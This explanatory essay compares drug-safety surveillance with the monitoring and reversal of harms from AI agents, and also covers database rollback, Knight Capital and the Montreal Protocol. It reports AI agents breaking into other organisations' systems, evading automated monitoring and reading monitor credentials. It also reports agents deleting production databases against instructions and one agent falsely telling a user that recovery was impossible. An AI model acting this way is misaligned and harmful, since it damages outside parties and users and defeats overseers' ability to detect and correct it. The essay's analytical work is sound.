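The early signal came in 2000 from a Merck trial called VIGOR, which gave rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, to 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the rofecoxib group had about half as many serious stomach problems. But it had more heart attacks. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, in groups of almost equal size.

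VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent more than three-quarters of heart attacks. That would be a large effect, although with only 22 cases, chance could have exaggerated the difference. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* questions why an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration took almost two years to first meet on the subject. Other researchers raised concerns in 2001, and *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis of unpublished VIGOR data that found a statistically significant increase in serious clotting events. Rofecoxib stayed in use while a less alarming explanation was still available, as the 737 MAX did after its first crash.

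APPROVe, the trial that ended sales of rofecoxib, was meant to find out whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Researchers gave rofecoxib to 1,287 people and a placebo to 1,299, and followed them for about two and a half years on average. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting events, including heart attacks and strokes, with rofecoxib (3.6 per cent) and 26 with the placebo (2.0 per cent). The risk was about 1.8 times as high with rofecoxib, which the review rounds to a twofold increase. The difference could not be explained by the placebo protecting the heart, and Merck withdrew the drug.

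#### How many people the drug harmed

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. APPROVe found about 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients, and *Early Identification* notes that this could mean 1.3 million extra events worldwide, which is roughly 16 for every 1,000 of the drug's 80 million users. The calculation assumes that every user faced the same added risk as the trial patients, who took the drug for years. The figure is probably too high because many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks, although many arthritis patients had a higher starting risk than the trial patients.

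Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States alone, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. The estimate of deaths has less support from the trials. In three trials listed in *NSAID Use*, 40 patients on rofecoxib had non-fatal heart attacks, against 11 in the comparison groups, but there were 11 coronary deaths on rofecoxib and 9 in the comparison groups. These trials don't show an increase in coronary deaths, but they had too few deaths to rule one out.

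#### Whether anyone could have known sooner

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* went back through linked European health records and found that a strong association between the drug and heart attacks was detectable by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the withdrawal. The estimated relative risk was 4.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72). But the researchers already knew which drug and illness to examine. In 2000 this would have been one of many thousands of possible pairs, and some harmless drugs would also have triggered alerts.

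Companies can also make harm harder to see. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the published report of ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial of rofecoxib, left out some participants' deaths. Outside doctors had no way of knowing about those deaths.

### The record of 462 withdrawn medicines

Vioxx's four years between signal and withdrawal were not unusual. Onakpoya and his co-authors searched regulators' records, reference books and the medical literature for drugs withdrawn because of adverse reactions and found 462 withdrawals, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median delay from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

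The first reports of harm came sooner after launch for newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. The improvement in reporting may be smaller than it appears, because a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the review only if its harm came to light within a few years.

Case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, were the best available evidence for 71 per cent of the withdrawals. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. Both findings fit the invented example above, because individual reports work best for harms that stand out. The review could not include drugs that nobody ever linked to the harm they caused, so the typical delay for all harmful drugs is probably longer than six years.

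Only 43 of the drugs, or 9 per cent, were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of those 179 may never have been on sale elsewhere. But the review found fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than on any other continent, and delays there were often longer than in Europe or North America. It cites a World Health Organization finding that only 4 per cent of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Noticing a harm in one country evidently does little for patients in another unless the regulator there hears about it and can act.

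### When agents broke into other organisations' systems

When an AI agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, the intrusion is more like the liver failures than the heart attacks, because it is a distinct event. The developer usually has a record of what the agent did, but the record only helps if someone reads it. The table gives the date someone discovered each intrusion and the date the public learned of it. All the cases happened during developers' own tests or internal runs in 2026.

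| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | Weekend of 11 July | Hugging Face in the week of 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | 19 June | By 12 August | 23–24 September | OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
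| A fourth Anthropic case | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Google learned of it in late July | 18 September | Apparently the testing company, Irregular |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the only organisation in the table known to have noticed an intrusion before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent system but not which model it used, so it reported the attack to law enforcement.

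Willison (2026) records in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of that disclosure to ask whether it had been affected. Three days later OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity in its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the intruders. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its own computers but didn't know whom to ask to stop the agents.

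Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, much as somebody had seen the signal in VIGOR and judged that it did not justify stopping. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

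Unlike drugs, which don't hide their side effects, these agents tried to avoid detection. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents got past automated checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face but tried less hard to stay hidden from people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, the agents also read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Alert counts may therefore understate the problem more as agents become more capable.

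#### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case was slower at almost every stage. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a government statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what it called billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

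The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. Word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The public heard more than three months after the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

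#### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic looked for intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. The speed of the review is encouraging, but it also suggests that Anthropic could have found the April intrusions much earlier. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the review missed a set of runs, including the January case.

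Irregular, which ran the tests that led to Anthropic's first three incidents, also ran Google's. It told Google about the Gemini intrusions at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes a Google executive saying it had made sure the three businesses knew. Google did not think it needed to tell the public, because the model had stopped by itself and its safety measures had worked.

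That is a reasonable argument about blame but a poor rule for surveillance. An agent that enters the wrong company's system and then stops is still evidence of how often agents do this, and other developers using the same testing company could have learned from it. OpenAI also did not disclose that agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it, according to CNA. OpenAI has said that no clear standard exists for reporting misaligned behaviour that doesn't look like a security incident (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

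Much of what the public knows about these cases seems to go back to Hugging Face detecting an intrusion. That detection led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led to Anthropic's review. Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular contacted Google a few days later. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, several of the other cases might still be unnoticed in developers' records.

### What developers must report

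California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The law covers four kinds of incident:

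- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

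A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and under the final law the harm must come from a single incident. The Medicare intrusion killed and injured nobody, so it probably didn't qualify. If it had, OpenAI's deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The Hugging Face attack might count under the fourth heading, since the agents evaded OpenAI's security checks, but lawyers could dispute whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

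Reporting an incident to California also does not notify the victim. The state may pass reports to its legislature, its governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to notify Australia.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins only once a model is on the market, whereas an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not confined to internal research, also took part, so the duty may have covered some of the incident. California's requirements are better on this point because reports must state whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

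### Harms that no incident report would show

These duties concern events that somebody can date and describe. Suppose a million households let an agent manage their bills, and it is slightly worse than they were at renewing home insurance. The share who let their insurance lapse by mistake each year rises from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent, leaving 5,000 more households uninsured. Each affected household sees only one missed renewal, which could have happened without the agent. No single lapse comes near the Californian threshold, and the developer may never discover anything to report.

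California lets members of the public submit reports, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, but like spontaneous drug reports, these depend on somebody suspecting the cause. Each report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It need not include how many people were using the model, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from the reports alone. The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, which should help officials spot conspicuous failures that recur.

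Finding the missed renewals would take a trial. With about 14,000 households using the agent and 14,000 managing their own bills, researchers would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference after a year. A company with a million customers could easily run a trial of this size, and much more cheaply than Merck could run APPROVe. But the developer has records of requests and payments, while the insurer knows which policies lapsed. Someone would have to link the two sets of records, as the European researchers did with prescriptions and heart attacks.

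A comparison group also gets harder to find as agents spread. Once nearly every household uses one, researchers have to compare this year's lapses with those from years when prices and insurers' rules were different. The few households still without an agent may be unusual in other ways. Before agents become that common, an operator can avoid this problem by introducing its agent in stages and choosing at random who gets it first.

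## Reversing what an agent has already done

Halting an agent doesn't cancel the instructions it has already given to other systems. The bank still processes the payment, the warehouse still packs the order, and the customer still reads the email.

The same thing can happen inside a single database. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a software tool change a row and then issued the usual command to cancel the change. The command had no effect because the tool had made the change final before reporting back. They could still repair the row, but only if they had saved its old value beforehand.

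### Saved states and transaction logs

The simplest repair is to save a copy of the data before the agent starts and restore it if something goes wrong. Engineers call this copy a snapshot or a checkpoint. People can restore it without understanding what the agent did, which helps in an emergency. But restoring a snapshot undoes every change made since it was taken. If the bakery chain takes one at midnight and its agent scrambles the order book at 2 pm, restoring it also deletes fourteen hours of genuine orders from the shops.

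A transaction log, which records every change to the database, reduces the loss. An operator can restore the midnight snapshot and replay the log up to 1:59 pm. Railway, a cloud company that hosts databases, offers both methods. Orders that arrived after 1:59 still disappear, although staff may be able to find them in the log and re-enter them.

Databases can also cancel a change exactly, as long as nobody has relied on it yet. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. The database can restore the old values until the program commits the transaction, which makes it final. Until then, the database usually locks the affected records so that nobody else can use them.

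An operator could in principle run an agent's whole task as one transaction and commit it only after checking the result, but this works badly for long tasks. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everyone else who needs the same records and is more likely to end in a deadlock, where two programs each wait for something the other has locked. The paper cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the number of records would mean 16 times as many deadlocks.

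Keeping a database transaction uncommitted while an agent spends an afternoon on a task can block other work on the same data. Snapshots, logs and uncommitted transactions also work only within the operator's own systems, so they can't undo an email that a bakery's agent has already sent to a customer.

### Compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long task into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, and committing each one immediately. They called such a task a saga. For each step, a programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that undoes what the step meant without necessarily returning the database to its earlier state. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

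T1, T2, ..., Tn

or

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

If a saga fails partway through, the system compensates for its completed steps in reverse order. The last step needs no compensation because no later step can fail.

Their example is an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 100 bookings when a saga adds one, and another customer then books, making 102. If the saga fails, writing back the old figure of 100 would wipe out the other customer's booking. The compensating transaction has to subtract one instead, which leaves the correct figure of 101.

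The method gives up some protection in return for speed. Other people can see and act on each step as soon as it commits. If the saga books the last seat on a flight, a customer may see that the flight is full and buy a ticket elsewhere, and cancelling the booking will not bring that customer back.

A compensating transaction can also fail, perhaps because it contains a bug or needs a file that no longer exists. The system can then neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested keeping a second version of the code that does the same job differently, or having a programmer fix the problem by hand. They admitted that manual repair was inelegant but thought it practical, since the saga would not lock any records while it waited.

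Some actions are harder to compensate. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and asking the bank to stop a mistaken cheque. But they thought a missile launch might be impossible to undo. If compensation is too difficult, it may be better to design the task so that the system can always finish it after an interruption. That works well for paying interest on every account at a bank, but it doesn't help when the task itself was a mistake.

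For AI agents, the biggest difficulty is probably that somebody has to write the compensations in advance. The programmer of a booking system knows its steps, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may combine tools in ways nobody planned for. An operator can limit the agent to tools that each have a tested compensation, but the agent can then do less.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's November 2026 study sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are. Some of the examples in the table are theirs.

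| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Reading a stock figure |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Placing an order that the buyer can cancel for a fixed fee |
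| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside body, or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | No adequate repair | Never act without explicit permission | Sending confidential information to an outsider |

Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that acted must already be able to write that state back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Logging everything is a weak assurance of reversibility because a good log can meet the first requirement while the other two fail.

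The study applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. It rated 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. The R4 tools, which are irreversible, made up about a fifth of the total and 57 per cent of the tools that change anything. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them. The study rated each tool by the most serious thing it can ordinarily do, and an operator can sometimes move a tool into a safer class by saving the old data first.

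The researchers drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed, and no independent raters have repeated the review. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their draft label, 67 moved to a higher class and six moved to a lower one. Only one of the 31 sampled R1 tools kept its label, the lowest share of any class, while 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools kept theirs. If the review is roughly right, the count of 115 is more likely to be too low than too high, and the least reliable labels are those on tools whose effects people thought they could reverse exactly.

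An operator could avoid many repairs by requiring approval for everything from R2 upwards, but this would interrupt the work often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often their rules would have required approval. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary tasks the model had completed would have needed no approval. Many of the tasks were customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, which involves many account changes, so other kinds of work may need fewer approvals.

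### A record, an invoice and an email

Suppose the bakery chain's agent also deals with the cafés that buy the chain's bread. It misreads a message and changes a café's delivery address in the customer database. It then pays a €4,000 flour invoice that a manager had already paid, and emails the café a price list meant for a competing café. The finance director halts the agent an hour later.

| Act | Class | Best available repair | What remains |
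|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the address | R1, if the bakery saved the old one | Write the old address back | Nothing, if no van has left yet |
| Paying the invoice twice | R2 or R3, depending on the supplier | A credit or refund | €4,000 missing for a week or two, and some staff time |
| Emailing the price list | R4 | An apology and a request to delete it | The café knows what its competitor pays |

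The bakery can fix the address easily only because it saved the old one beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi put a general tool for changing database records in R4, since it can overwrite data for which no copy exists, but the saved copy brings this particular edit down to R1. If a van had already taken the bread to the wrong place, restoring the record would still be worthwhile, but the café would have had no bread that morning.

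The payment is R2 if the supplier's contract entitles the bakery to a credit against the next invoice, and R3 if staff have to persuade the supplier or ask the bank for help. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a manager at Rubrik, a software company that sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, said that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

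The apology is the kind of second letter Garcia-Molina and Salem had in mind. It may save the relationship, but the café can still use the prices in its next negotiation. The morning's work as a whole is R4 because it is classified by its most serious effect.

The bakery could reduce this risk by having the agent make the changes that staff can reverse first and send the email last. Someone could then check everything before the agent sends the email, which is the one step that nobody can undo.

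The classes measure how reversible an action is, not how serious it is. A mistaken €4 million payment might be R2 and still bankrupt the bakery before the refund arrived, while an R4 email might contain nothing worse than a typo.

### Repairs that destroy later work

Restoring an earlier version can also do damage if people have kept working since the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files. A tool edited each file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the tool's edit.

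Restoring the copy saved before the tool's edit erased the other person's later work every time. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since that edit, which protected the later work but left the mistake in place. A third method, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy with both later versions. It removed the mistake and kept the other person's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

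Their database tests had a similar result. After a tool created a table and someone added a row to it, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have passed. In Git, a system programmers use to track versions of their code, a command to undo the latest change removed a colleague's contribution and left the agent's in place, because the colleague's was more recent.

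The researchers chose these small, artificial tests to look for problems, so the tests don't show how often such losses happen in practice. The edits also came one after another, whereas people in a busy company may be changing the same data during the repair. But the basic problem is the same as with the airline's seat count, and it gets worse the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. The bakery might have a handful of later changes to protect after an hour, but it would have thousands after eight weeks or so, which is how long OpenAI took to discover the Medicare intrusion.

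If an agent keeps notes between tasks, those may need correcting too. The bakery's agent may have noted that the café has moved. If staff correct only the customer database, the agent could read its note the following week and change the address again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs correct everything that derives from a bad memory, or whether they last once the agent starts learning again. Most of those papers were about keeping harmful material out or blocking its immediate effects.

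*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Researchers had concentrated on helping agents store and retrieve information, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, and commercial products may have recovery features that researchers haven't written about.

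### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his company's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him the data was gone for good and a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had hallucinated its advice. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation before answering.

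Vanlightly compares this with a case involving Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and lost the files by moving them, one at a time, to a folder that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that nonexistent folder. An agent that has misunderstood what it did will have trouble repairing it, so Vanlightly suggests that recovery may have to rely on people or separate systems. Lemkin's experience supports this, since he recovered his data only by ignoring the agent.

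The PocketOS case did more damage to the business, although the data was eventually recovered. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it deleted a storage volume at Railway, using an access token with very broad permissions. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and the volume's backups.

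PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. In Crane's account, as Botcrawl reports it, the company rebuilt customer records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and nearly halted some clients' business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of a fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full" and was extending its 48-hour delay on deletions. The extension would let a customer cancel a similar deletion the next day.

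PocketOS was lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume. Another customer, who had deleted data inside a database, asked for the same rescue in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply called the two situations "very different" because Railway has safeguards for volume deletion. Deleting tables inside a database presumably looks like ordinary use to a hosting company. Operators therefore need their own backups, kept where the agent's login cannot delete them.

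### Knight Capital

In 2012, an attempt to repair failing software at Knight Capital made the failure worse. Knight was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software was not an AI agent, but the failure is well documented. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent some of its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, which kept an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag now started the new function on seven servers, but it still started Power Peg on the eighth.

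Power Peg originally stopped sending orders to the exchanges once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not test Power Peg again. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders without a limit.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they uninstalled the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This reversed only half of the change. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Unlike the airlines that reloaded a proven earlier version of the A320 software, Knight went back to code that it had not used for nine years.

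In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, which was in effect the cost of compensating for the trades.

That still did not help the other investors who were trading at the time. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Some investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one.

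The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the servers first would have limited the damage, whatever the staff then did to the software, but customers' orders would have had to wait until Knight found another way to fill them.

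## Replacing the function: the CFC phase-out and substitutes for agents

When nobody takes over the work of a halted system, people tend to bring the system back or turn to something worse. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best-known case of permanently withdrawing a whole class of technology, and it worked largely because industry replaced the chemicals one use at a time.

### What CFCs did

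CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean circuit boards.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them drift through the lower atmosphere for decades. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, ultraviolet light breaks them apart once they reach the upper stratosphere, and this frees chlorine. In its simplest form, the reaction that follows has two steps:

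Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule and the second releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica, where a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air. Clouds form in that air, and chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles to make the destruction possible (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026). British scientists reported the thinning in 1985. The thinning matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

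### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It limited how much of each group of chemicals a country could produce and consume, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials could calculate consumption from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators.

The modest first schedule required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. They could do this quickly because the treaty lets members speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers without every country ratifying a new agreement.

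Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose export markets and, if it had no factories of its own, most of its supply.

Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the threshold as less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year when the treaty took effect in that country. These countries had to end CFC production and consumption by 2010, and from the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of switching. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Expanding the Watch*.

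The fund is still running because some later chemicals remain in use. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, calls this adequate. But during the talks, allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reported that the treaty's own expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum covers roughly 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate.

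The treaty allowed exemptions where no substitute was ready. For example, manufacturers could keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after 1996. Some uses have lacked a substitute for much longer. Developed countries stopped making halons, a related group of fire-extinguishing gases, at the end of 1993, but the treaty's members were still discussing the use of halon 1301 in civil aircraft in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

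Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says that hundreds of experts contribute. For the latest review, they wrote several drafts, sent them to outside reviewers and met in Geneva in July 2026 to settle the summary. The reviews gave governments regular occasions to tighten the schedule, which they did several times.

### Production fell quickly and the ozone layer is recovering slowly

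By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the substances already emitted are taking far longer to leave the atmosphere. CFC-11, one of the two most widely used CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of roughly 50 years, so about 37 per cent of any year's emissions are still in the air after 50 years and about 14 per cent after 100.

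The 2022 assessment is the latest published in full, as the complete 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. It projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* put the Antarctic recovery somewhat later, in the 2070s.

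The ozone hole in a single year can make the treaty look more or less effective than it is. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex. One of the scientists involved estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting material as in 2000.

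### Why countries agreed to it

People who want to copy the Montreal Protocol disagree about what made it work. One common explanation is that only a few companies had to change. A small group of chemical manufacturers made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. This made negotiation easier, but it doesn't explain why those companies accepted regulation, since a small industry can also be good at resisting it.

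The availability of substitutes is only a partial explanation, because in 1987 they existed for only some uses. Aerosol makers could switch to other propellants, and the United States had already banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. But nobody was selling a replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners in commercial quantities. DuPont had largely dropped its search for one in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Once the treaty guaranteed a market, several companies raced to supply it. Some electronics firms changed how they soldered circuit boards so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. Many of the substitutes that later made the deadline look easy to meet seem to have been developed because of it.

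DuPont's change of position is often described as the turning point. In 1975 the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were harmful, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was insufficient. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop production altogether. Sceptics point out that CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and that it stood to profit from patented replacements. The scientific evidence and the commercial incentives probably both influenced the decision. Governments had signed the treaty six months before DuPont agreed to a full phase-out, so that decision can help to explain the stricter cuts of 1990 and 1992 but not the original agreement.

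The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on the costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he discusses how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the cost to the United States would be $21 billion. It estimated the benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at $1,373 billion if the US acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined. The estimates ran to 2165, and their size depends heavily on the value placed on a life saved a century from now. But even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would have been worth about six and a half times its cost. Sunstein concludes that the United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did, which was not true of later climate treaties.

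In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett accepts that the favourable costs mattered but thinks they can't account for near-universal membership. A poor country could have let others protect the ozone layer while it sold cheap CFCs. In Barrett's account, the trade ban removed most of the gain from staying out, and the fund removed most of the cost of joining. The timing supports him. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to create the fund, and both had made clear that they expected help with the costs. Barrett's account adds to Sunstein's explanation of why the United States led by showing why countries with less to gain followed.

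### What the production limits missed

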